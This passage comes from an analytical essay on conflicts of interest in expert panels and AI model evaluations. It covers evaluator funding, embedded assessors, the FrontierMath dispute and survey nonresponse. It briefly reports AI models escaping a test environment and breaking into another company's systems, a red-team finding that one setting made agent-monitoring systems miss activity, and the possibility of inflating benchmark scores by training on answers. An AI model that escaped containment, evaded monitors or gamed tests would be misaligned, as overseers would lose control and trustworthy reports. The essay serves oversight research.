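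Companies also want advisers who know the subject, so members with ties may differ from others in expertise as well as income. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak positive relation between ties and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, and a significant negative one under a broader definition. Members' characteristics, such as their level of expertise, predicted votes better than financial ties did. After an act of Congress effectively excluded members with ties, the average expertise of the committees fell sharply. Cooper and Golec report that voting for approval then went up, whereas concerns about industry money would have suggested a fall. Other things may have changed in the same years, including the drugs, so the loss of expertise isn't the only possible cause.

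Four of the sponsor's advisers will tilt a committee whether the fees changed their minds or the company picked people who already agreed with it. For someone assembling a panel, the cause matters mainly because it affects the remedy. If the fees changed the advisers' minds, ending them early enough might help. If the company picked people who already agreed with it, the tilt is a composition effect and would remain even if every adviser returned the money.

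### Ties through advocacy groups

Drug committees also seat a patient representative and a consumer representative. Few of these people take money from drug companies directly, but many help to run organisations that do. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) traced these indirect ties at 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. They identified the advocacy groups in which each representative was active in the year of the meeting, and searched the groups' websites and annual reports for pharmaceutical donors.

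At 38% of the meetings, at least one representative was active in a group with pharmaceutical funding. At 11%, the donors included the sponsor of the drug under review. The true figures are probably higher, because Kanter and Mankowitz assumed that a group had no such donors in any year for which they couldn't identify them. Representatives often didn't disclose the affiliation at the meeting, and when they did, the disclosure didn't tell the audience who funded the group. The form on which members report their interests to the agency covers such ties under "Other Involvements", a catch-all section that takes up about 2% of the form.

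Kanter and Mankowitz didn't measure whether these ties affected votes. Two representatives on a committee of a dozen, like any two members, can change the outcome only when the vote is close. Here too, selection makes the effect of funding hard to identify, since a group for people with an untreated disease wants new drugs regardless of who funds the group.

The association is much stronger among members of the public who speak at the hearings. In the studies that Gentilini and colleagues reviewed, speakers with financial ties had between 3.0 and 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony. But some speakers were there because a company had paid their fare (Lurie and colleagues counted 47 such cases), and a sponsor has little reason to pay for a critic to attend. These speakers don't vote, so their ties can affect the vote only if their testimony persuades a voting member.

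### What carries over to AI panels

When a panel decides by majority, biased votes can leave the outcome unchanged. When it reports a mean, each biased rating shifts the result. If four of twelve raters each put a risk ten percentage points lower than they would have without their financial ties, the mean falls by 3.3 points, no matter how closely the other eight agree, though the median may not change.

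Pham-Kanter's result for members with several clients may not apply to AI panels. Companies with rival drugs have opposed interests in an approval. AI companies also have opposed interests when a panel ranks their models, but they may all prefer the same answer when it judges whether advanced AI is dangerous enough to need strict regulation. An expert who consults for three of them would then have three financial ties favoring that answer.

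Missing data is the main obstacle to studying AI panels in the same way. Lurie needed only public transcripts, but few AI panels publish their members' ties or individual ratings, let alone both. The drug record itself will grow only if the FDA keeps holding votes, which Lurie urged it to do in testimony for CSPI (2024), a consumer group. The number of drug committee meetings had already fallen from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021.

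AI panels sometimes have a good reason for withholding individual answers. The organisers of a Delphi study promise participants anonymity, and publishing a table of names, employers and ratings would break that promise. They could instead publish ratings grouped by type of tie, but if only one member of a twelve-person panel worked for a frontier AI company, that member's rating would still be identifiable.

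## When the rated company chooses or pays the evaluator

An AI company can usually choose the outside evaluator that tests its model and decide not to invite that evaluator back. This gives even evaluators with no financial stake in the company a reason to please it. A drug company, by contrast, can't choose who sits on the FDA committee that votes on its drug or drop a member who votes no.

A conflicted person has a secondary interest, such as shares in the company under review. A conflicted arrangement gives the rated company power over the rating, because the company chooses the evaluator, sets the fee, or controls what the evaluator may see or publish. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the conflict would remain if the whole evaluation team were replaced by strangers with no shares in the company and no friends there. A personal conflict would end, but a conflicted arrangement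 would remain because the new team would also want the company to hire them again.

An evaluator's personal investments can create a conflict of interest even when the evaluator's contract does not, and the reverse is also true. A government tester who owns shares in an AI company has a personal conflict, even if the testing arrangement is otherwise sound. A scrupulous evaluator with no investments still has a conflict if the rated company can decline to renew the contract. Recusing people who hold shares, as the evaluators' own guidance recommends, helps only in the tester's case.

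### Who evaluates frontier models

Developers still do most of the testing themselves. In 2026, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards (the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks) to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, about 353 (68%) were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared across several developers, and some took money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provided much of the funding. The concentration was significantly greater than chance would produce, though funding is rarely distributed at random in any field.

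The mapping could include a funder only if the evaluator or the funder had disclosed the payment, so the true overlap between funders and rated companies is probably larger than the mapping shows. The mapping also started from evaluations that developers had chosen to cite, so it would miss a test that a company commissioned and then left out of its system card. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive conceding, about his own company's long reports, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

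The 68% is a share of evaluations, with a quick benchmark run counting as much as a month of outside investigation. It therefore can't show whose results decided whether a model was released.

### Access, timing and publication

When developers share non-public information with evaluators, they almost always do so under confidential, individually negotiated contracts, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Regulators and the public rarely see these contracts, which set the scope of the work, the evaluator's access and its right to publish. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that carry out such evaluations, so they would gain from a larger market for audits but also know the contracts at first hand.

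Limited access can prevent an evaluator from answering the question it set out to investigate. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

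A warning is easiest to act on early. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes. By then, acting on a bad result could delay the launch. Testing this late also can't prevent harm that a model does inside the company during development, as in the Hugging Face incident.

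Developers also have a say in publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before the findings are published. This is reasonable for a security hole, since publishing it early would help attackers, but the delay also lets a company announce a problem and its solution on the same day. Charnock and colleagues mention a more worrying option, an exit clause that would let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before the findings are published. Companies would have most reason to use it when the findings were bad, so the published reports would give too favourable a picture even if each one was accurate.

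### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders much more access. On 12 September Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the essay also committed Anthropic to letting evaluators work inside the company permanently. Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI the same day, promising "employee-like access".

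Embedding, as the practice is called, had already exposed at least one problem that outsiders would probably have missed. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing one setting made the systems misclassify the agents' activity, so the activity was much less likely to be checked. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

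Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Under Anthropic's criteria for independence, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, but Anthropic still chooses them.

OpenAI named four embedded assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its agreement. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. For six weeks its staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and read selected internal evaluations. Transluce has editorial control of its report and may say which requests for access OpenAI refused. A committee of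 the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

OpenAI keeps a lot of control under the same agreement. It approves the individual staff members, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That is a serious gap, because risks from internal use are the main reason Charnock and colleagues give for embedding evaluators. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like".

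Critics made the same complaint about the whole programme. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the pilot didn't meet Altman's pledge.

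Apollo Research had insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its four-month pilot, and by early December it was using that right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the work, which might leave Apollo unable to say whether the models can act against users. Such a right doesn't give an evaluator better evidence, but it stops readers from mistaking a restricted search for a thorough one that found no problems.

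### FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over a developer's funding concerned FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished problems written by professional mathematicians. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released it in November 2024, when the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. Epoch AI disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known.

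OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. A developer with the answers could train its model on them or keep choosing the version that scored best. Either would raise the score without making the model better at mathematics.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied in January 2025 that the organisation had made a mistake. He said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and had supported withholding a set of problems from OpenAI itself. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score was legitimate but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

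In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 and measured about 10%. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI tested in December, OpenAI had probably allowed more computing power, and Epoch AI used a newer set of problems. But outsiders couldn't tell whether these differences or misconduct explained the result. A written ban on training on the problems and a larger hidden set would have helped.

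OpenAI's money also had a benefit, because original problems from research mathematicians are expensive. Without it, the benchmark might have been smaller or come later. The relationship has continued, and Epoch AI now discloses it. Epoch AI's *our funding* lists OpenAI as a client for the original benchmark and for two further FrontierMath projects in 2026, one of them an audit of the data. It also lists Google DeepMind as a client, for an evaluation of DeepMind's own mathematics system on FrontierMath. So at least two companies that compete on the benchmark have paid the organisation that runs it.

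### How paid evaluators become lenient

An evaluator that depends on repeat business stands to lose money by reporting bad news. Suppose a contract brings in $1 million a year, would normally last another four years, and is 30 percentage points more likely to end after a harsh report. The harsh report then costs the evaluator an expected $1.2 million in revenue. A report that is too lenient hurts the evaluator only if the mistake is discovered. When the risk is a rare catastrophe, that may never happen, or may happen long after the people who signed the report have moved on.

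Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators can be biased towards the client without realising it. They also point out that evaluators who take no money face similar pressure because they need access to future models. Transluce, for instance, intends to follow its pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027, and the details are still undecided.

A company can also get a favourable rating from honest evaluators by shopping around. Suppose the true risk from a model is 20%, and the evaluators make independent errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points. If the company asks three of them and publishes only the lowest estimate, the published figure will average just under 16%. If the standard deviation is ten points, it will average about 11.5%. This is a composition effect, because the company changes no individual estimate but chooses the panel after seeing the answers. Shopping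 around lowers the published figure most where experts disagree most, which is a concern for AI risk because expert estimates of it vary widely.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the credit rating agencies that graded the securities they wanted to sell. A bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could go to another. According to Kalkar and colleagues, securities backed by risky mortgages carried the top grade as a result, investors relied on it, and both the grades and the securities collapsed with the housing market.

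The history can't show how much of the failure came from who paid the agencies. The agencies also relied on models that underestimated the chance of house prices falling nationwide, and an agency with no clients to please could have made the same mistake. Isolating the effect of payment requires changing the terms for some auditors and not for others.

### The trial in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants that were likely to pollute heavily had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In a two-year experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state regulator to change these terms for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants, while the other half kept the old system. The changes for the treated plants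 were as follows.

1. The organisers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant couldn't pick a friendly one.
2. A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, meant to cover the cost of a proper audit.
3. Independent technical staff visited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

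Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors working under the new terms were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

Honest reports also led the plants to pollute less. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the plants under the old system, and the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator, made the largest cuts.

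The trial doesn't show which change produced the results, because every treated plant received the changes as a package. Comparing the two years doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of the accuracy bonuses, which began only in the second year, because auditors were also gaining experience of the re-checks by then. Any ranking of the changes would be a guess, but random assignment and central payment seem unlikely to be enough on their own. They remove an auditor's reason to please the plant, but an auditor on a fixed fee can still save money by staying at home and inventing the readings, which re-checks make risky.

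Some auditors worked for plants in both groups, and they reported more truthfully under the new terms. The improvement therefore came from changing the arrangement, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

How far this applies to AI depends on what the evaluator reports. A second team can repeat a pollution reading, and it can also re-run a test of how often a model gives dangerous instructions if the developer keeps the same version available. But if the evaluator judges that a model has a 2% chance of contributing to a catastrophe, a second team can only offer its own judgement. A bonus for agreement would then reward evaluators for guessing what the second team will say.

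### The case for letting companies pay

The best argument for evaluations that companies commission is that they give evaluators better access. A company that has invited an evaluator has a reason to explain its systems and answer questions, and METR's discovery at Anthropic depended on that sort of help. A company that regards an evaluator as an opponent may provide only what the law requires.

Expertise is also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI safety evaluation. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* weighs companies' conflicts of interest against the information and skill that good tests require, and includes development by the companies themselves among its four options.

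Speed is also a problem if a public body appoints the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at leading laboratories, so a body that needed three months to appoint an evaluator would always be reporting on the previous model.

These are good reasons for a company to hire evaluators when it wants to find its own faults. A lenient report is then of little use to it, because an attacker may find any weakness the evaluator misses. They are weaker reasons for letting the company choose who certifies its safety to regulators, customers or the public, because it can then profit from a lenient report. Evaluators' access also doesn't have to depend on the company's goodwill. Charnock and colleagues note that bank examiners and nuclear inspectors have legal authority to work on site.

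A company can pay for an evaluation without choosing the evaluator. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, but they can't take their applications to a more lenient agency. Making AI companies pay for evaluation seems fair, because they profit from the products and know most about the risks. The danger comes mainly from letting them choose the evaluator.

### Three state laws

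Illinois, California and Connecticut passed laws on independent AI evaluation in 2026 that address different parts of the problem. The table is based on the summary by Kalkar and colleagues, who call the evaluators "independent verification organizations".

| | Illinois (SB 315) | California (SB 813) | Connecticut (HB 5222) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies undergo evaluation? | Yes, large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | No | No, it is a voluntary pilot |
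| Who approves evaluators? | The law names no approving body | A state agency | The state, which may approve up to five |
| Requirement for evaluators | Competent and financially independent of frontier companies | Expertise, independence and documented methods | Expert-led; they apply risk standards set by the state |
| Main subject | Catastrophic risks from models | Safety and risk, mainly of models | Risks of AI systems in use |

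Only Illinois makes audits mandatory. The wording that Charnock and colleagues quote requires each developer to "annually retain a third party", which appears to let the company choose its auditor. An auditor hardly seems fully independent financially of the client that retains it, unless the ordinary audit fee doesn't count. If it doesn't, the law would exclude auditors who own shares in a developer but allow those who hope to keep its business, so it would address auditors' personal conflicts much better than the conflict created when a company chooses and pays its own auditor.

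California checks the evaluators but doesn't require companies to use them. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Approval could keep out an evaluator with no real methods, but a company could still choose the approved evaluator it expects to be most favorable.

Connecticut lets a company that passes use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This should attract volunteers, but it also strengthens the temptation to look for an easy pass. With no more than five approved evaluators, the state could at least watch for one that passes every company.

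### A fund that assigns the evaluator

None of these laws, as Kalkar and colleagues summarise them, gives anyone other than the company the job of matching evaluators to models. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving that job to a separately governed administrator, which would select and assign the evaluators and pay them from a common fund. Companies would pay compulsory fees into the fund on a sliding scale, and neither they nor the evaluators would help govern the administrator.

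Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a test plan. The administrator would first reject plans that were technically inadequate or insecure, then compare the costs of the rest, and either rotate the work or hold a competition. A company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications, but it couldn't propose a replacement. Evaluators would be paid as they completed agreed stages of the work, whatever they found. Part of the fund would pay for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto that.

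This is close to the Gujarat design, with central payment, outside assignment and re-checks. The main difference is that the administrator would use its judgement to assign evaluators, whereas Gujarat assigned them at random. Judgement makes sense when the jobs need different skills, since a specialist in biological weapons may know little about monitoring software agents. But it also gives evaluators a reason to please the administrator. If the administrator cared mostly about catastrophic risks, or mostly about avoiding trouble with the industry, evaluators who wanted more work would learn to write plans that matched those priorities.

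A voluntary version of the fund would be weaker. Meta pays for the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions on users' posts, through a trust that started with $130 million. Meta can't take that money back, but the board relies on the company to add more.

Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. That incentive is attractive for ordinary accidents, but an insurer whose policy caps its losses has little reason to care how far a catastrophe would exceed the cap. Brundage and colleagues do not yet recommend any payment model because there is so little evidence on how the alternatives perform.

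The fund would also need institutions that don't exist, and enough evaluators to make assignments hard to predict. If only two organisations can test a model for a particular danger, the company has a good chance of guessing which one it will get. Re-checks would be easier to introduce first. A state could pay a second team to repeat a random sample of tests from each audit, even while companies still chose the first team. It would have to require developers to keep the tested version of the model available.

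## How invitation, response and dropout shape the answer

An independent administrator could take the choice of evaluator away from the company, but somebody still has to choose. In surveys and forecasting panels, the result can depend on whom the organiser invites, who replies and who drops out, even if nobody involved has a conflict of interest.

### How shares turn into an answer

For a mean, the size of a composition effect follows from a short formula. If a panel consists of $k$ groups, and group $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of the panel and has a mean estimate of $m_i$, the panel's mean is

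$$M = w_1m_1 + w_2m_2 + \dots + w_km_k$$

Suppose worried researchers put some risk at 10% on average and relaxed researchers put it at 2%. If the worried ones are a fifth of the panel, the mean is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If they are three fifths, it is 6.8%. With only two groups, the change in the mean equals the change in one group's share times the gap between the groups' averages, here 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 percentage points. So over-representing a group shifts the mean only if its members also hold different views from the rest of the panel.

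The median can jump when the majority changes, as it did in the earlier panel of ten. If every worried researcher says exactly 10% and every relaxed one exactly 2%, raising the worried share from 49% to 51% moves the mean only from 5.92% to 6.08%, but it moves the median from 2% to 10%, because the middle respondent is now a worried one. Real opinions overlap, so real jumps are usually smaller. People also favor round numbers, and when many give the same answer, the median can stay the same even as the panel's composition changes.

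### A survey of 2,778 authors

The forecast quoted earlier, of a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, comes from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the sample in unusual detail. The researchers collected about 21,800 names of people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 didn't work. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) responded.

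This list of names, the sampling frame, determines who counts as an expert. It includes a doctoral student with one conference paper but leaves out an engineer who trains frontier models and doesn't publish, an economist, or a specialist in biological weapons. Changing the frame among similar people seems to matter little, though. The previous survey, in 2022, covered only two of the six venues. Grace and colleagues compared researchers who had published in those two with researchers from the four new ones. The two groups' dates for machines outperforming humans at every task differed by about three months. Their dates for the automation of every occupation differed by about six years, which is still small for a forecast that runs into the next century.

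The organisers tried the survey on two small groups, offering $50 to one and nothing to the other. The paid group responded much better, so they offered everyone the money. They also sent at least four reminders. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people's opinions about risk wouldn't affect whether they took part.

A response rate of 15% is ordinary for this kind of survey. One analysis that Grace and colleagues cite would predict about 10% for a survey with more than 20,000 invitations. Nonresponse bias arises when the people who answer differ in their views from the people who don't. If the 15% were a random draw from the 18,459, they would represent the whole group very well, even at this response rate.

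Grace and colleagues compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, searching public sources for their sex, region, employer and citations.

| Group | Presence among respondents | How the group's answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% as common as among non-respondents | Same median risk of extinction as academics |
| Women | 66% as common as among non-respondents | Less extreme outcomes, both good and bad |
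| Authors with 1,000 or more citations | 69% as likely to respond as the base rate | Hardly any difference on extremely bad outcomes |
| Researchers from Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the base rate | Human-level machines about 11 years earlier, and a higher median risk of extinction (10% against 5%) |

Among respondents whose background is known, about 39% took their first degree in Asia. If such people responded at 84% of the overall rate, they made up about 46% of those invited. Under the formula, multiplying this seven-point difference by the 11-year gap for Asia shows that correcting the panel would bring the forecast forward by roughly 0.8 years. This figure is approximate because the published forecast isn't a simple mean of dates. The correction would also raise the risk estimate, whereas most critics of the survey suspect it would lower it. Women's answers differ too, but women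 are only about a tenth of the population, so correcting for their response rate can't change the overall result much.

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024. In October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon", and none seem to have appeared since. The 2023 wave is therefore still the latest with published results, although AI has progressed rapidly in the three years since.

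### People who start and don't finish

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, reports in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that 95% of the people who answered anything in 2023 reached the end. She was replying to critics who suggested that unconcerned researchers quit when they reached the questions about extinction, leaving the worried ones to answer them. Many questions have few answers because the software showed each respondent a random selection. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it.

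Her reply holds for 2023. Of the 2,778 respondents, 2,704 answered a question about the long-run effects of machines that outperform humans at every task. Of those who answered, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome (the example given was human extinction). The share among all respondents would be 37% if the 74 who did not answer had all given less than 10%, and 40% if they had all given at least 10%.

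The same calculation gives a wider range for the 2022 survey, which only 73% of respondents finished. Of the 738 people who started, 559 answered the question, and 48% of those gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Depending on what the other 179 thought, the share among everyone who started could be anywhere from 36% to 61%. Dropout alone could therefore account for the fall from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, so the fall doesn't necessarily show that researchers became less worried in the year after ChatGPT came out. The median stayed at 5% in both years because many respondents pick exactly 5%, while the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

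### People who never answer

Much more can go wrong among the 85% who didn't respond at all. Suppose that 40% of respondents are concerned about catastrophe, which is close to the real 38%, and that concerned people are $r$ times as likely to answer as everyone else. If $s$ is the share of respondents who are concerned and $p$ is the true share, then

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{r}\cdot\frac{s}{1-s}$$

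With $s$ at 40%, the odds among respondents are 0.4/0.6, or 0.667. If concerned people answer 1.5 times as often as unconcerned people, the true odds are 0.444, which makes the true share about 31%. If they answer twice as often, the true share is 25%. If unconcerned people instead answer 1.5 times as often, perhaps because worried people find the subject unpleasant, the true share is 50%.

Instead of guessing $r$, a sceptic could ask for the worst case. Concerned respondents make up 15% × 40% = 6% of everyone invited. If none of the 85% who didn't respond is concerned, the true share is 6%, and if all of them are, it is 91%. The responses alone can't rule out either figure, but both are implausible, because no voluntary survey gets a reply from everyone in one camp. For the true share to be 6%, every concerned researcher invited must have replied, along with fewer than one in ten of the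 others. For it to be 91%, every unconcerned researcher must have replied, but only about 7% of the concerned ones. The worst-case range was informative about dropout only because so few people dropped out, whereas for any survey with a 15% response rate it is 85 points wide, however well the survey was run, so it can't distinguish a good survey from a bad one.

It is more useful to ask how large $r$ would have to be to overturn a particular finding. The finding that gets the most attention is that the median AI researcher gives at least a 5% chance to something like human extinction. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, 1.37 times as many as put it lower. If people with that view were about 1.4 times as likely to respond as the rest, fewer than half of all those invited would hold it, and the median among everyone invited would be below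 5%.

A ratio of 1.4 isn't large. In the comparison of respondents with non-respondents, industry researchers, women and highly cited authors were all underrepresented by more than that. Those are differences between demographic groups, and nobody has measured whether response rates also differ by opinion about risk, but a difference of this size wouldn't be surprising.

Grace thinks it highly implausible that people motivated by AI risk produced the 5% median, and she has several arguments.

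1. Most recipients couldn't have known that the survey was about risk. The invitation didn't mention it, and extinction first came up on the third page of questions. Some could have recognised the organisers' names or looked up the earlier surveys, but when she varied the logos and affiliations in 2022, response rates showed no clear pattern.
2. There aren't enough AI safety enthusiasts. Only 10.3% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.
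3. The median doesn't depend on them. Among people who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was still 5%. (Among those who had thought about it a lot, it was 9%.)

The last argument is the strongest, since people who can hardly remember thinking about a danger probably didn't take a fifteen-minute survey because of it. It rebuts the idea that a committed minority captured the survey. It is weaker against a milder bias, in which people who feel vaguely uneasy about AI are slightly more likely to respond, and people who find questions about its future silly are slightly more likely to delete the email. Grace knows of a few researchers who declined because of their opinions. In 2024 she gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part. Only twelve people out of tens of thousands did, too few to settle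 much. Two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down.

The exact median is less secure than Grace suggests, but the finding that many researchers put the risk at 5% or more is safer. Even if those researchers were twice as likely to respond as the others, they would still be about 41% of everyone invited. No plausible difference in response rates would make theirs a fringe opinion. If the true median is below 5%, it might be 2% or 3%, which is still not reassuring for an outcome of this kind.

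Critics have also pointed to the survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on reducing AI risk. Grace answers that money for such surveys is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of it goes to respondents to reduce bias. This may well be true, but people are poor judges of their own conflicts of interest. More persuasively, the team registered its 2023 analysis in advance and published the anonymised data, so anyone who suspects bias can check for it.

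The survey has other weaknesses that have nothing to do with who answered, including a strong sensitivity to how the organisers worded the questions.

### A Delphi panel of risk specialists

Saeri and colleagues sought a different sort of expert for their Delphi study of 24 AI risks, which ran from September to November 2025. Participants needed either two years in a relevant job, such as AI governance or safety research, or three substantial contributions on AI governance and risk. These criteria suit a study that covers topics from discrimination to autonomous weapons, which few people who publish machine-learning papers have studied. But someone who looked into AI risk, concluded that it was overblown and returned to building recommendation systems would probably not be eligible.

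The researchers emailed people in a database they had built from conference lists, publications and referrals, asked participants to nominate colleagues, put up a public form where people could nominate themselves, and approached others through professional networks. They could track responses only for the database and the colleague nominations, where 163 of 826 people (20%) took part. No response rate is available for the remaining panellists, roughly 109 of 272, or two in five. The formula for $r$ can't be applied to the public form because nobody knows how many people saw it and didn't respond. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who nominate themselves may be more concerned than other experts.

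Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. If governments and companies carry on as they are, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing one within five years. With "pragmatic" countermeasures, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. The table lists the five risks the panel rated most severe, with 95% confidence intervals.

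| Risk | Raters | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

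The number of raters varies by risk because panellists chose their own areas of expertise and estimated the probability of harm only within them. The largest group, 163 people, rated the lack of transparency in AI systems, and the smallest, 34, rated environmental harm. The study's ranking of risks therefore comes from 24 overlapping panels rather than one, each made up of people who had chosen to specialise in the risk they rated.

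Environmental harm is one of the five risks that stayed above 10% even with countermeasures, at 12%, but only 34 of the 272 panel members rated it. If the other 238 would have said 4%, a hypothetical figure, the mean for the whole panel would have been 0.125 × 12% + 0.875 × 4% = 5%, and environmental harm would have dropped off the list. The 34 may be right, since they know more about the subject than colleagues who study deepfakes. But the confidence intervals account only for random variation among people like the raters, not for the possibility that specialists in a risk see it differently from everyone else.

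One question did go to all 272 people, who each picked the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, and centralisation of power came second with 24%. Both are also near the top of the severity ranking, so their position there probably doesn't depend on who specialises in them. But excessive reliance on AI systems came eighth among the whole panel's concerns and twentieth in severity.

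Employees of frontier AI companies have the most obvious financial interests, but they could hardly have affected the result. There were only nine on the panel, about 4% of those who gave their type of employer. If their estimates had differed from everyone else's by ten percentage points, including them would have moved the panel's mean by 0.4 points. Recruiting people who work on AI risk could easily have moved it much more.

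Dropout is a particular problem in a Delphi study because members see the group's answers between rounds. A member who finds that everybody else disagrees may revise the estimate, defend it, or stop replying. If eight of ten members say 5% and two say 40%, the mean is 12%. If the two outliers leave after the first round, the remaining members all say 5%, and the study seems to have produced a consensus although nobody has changed their mind.

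In the study by Saeri and colleagues, 214 of the 272 experts (79%) completed all three rounds, which is good for a long questionnaire. Most of the study's 188 named authors were also panellists, and the prospect of authorship may have encouraged people to stay. If the 58 who left had estimates ten percentage points below those of the people who stayed, leaving them out would raise the mean by about two points. That wouldn't change the main findings, but it could move a risk's mean estimate from just below 10% to just above it. The study's data are public, so other researchers can compare the early answers of those who left with everyone else's.

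### Surveys of AI safety researchers

When the population is small, a survey's result depends heavily on the organiser's contacts. Two surveys of AI safety researchers published within weeks of each other in 2021 reached noticeably different conclusions about what the field believed.

*Existential risk from AI survey results* reports responses from May 2021. The organiser worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism about AI, and said openly that he thought the risk was high. He sent two questions to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI, and asked contacts at five other organisations to pass them on to colleagues who worked on long-term AI risk. About 117 people received the survey and 44 (38%) replied. The median estimate was a 20% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because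 humanity did too little technical safety research, and a 30% chance that it would be drastically worse because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended.

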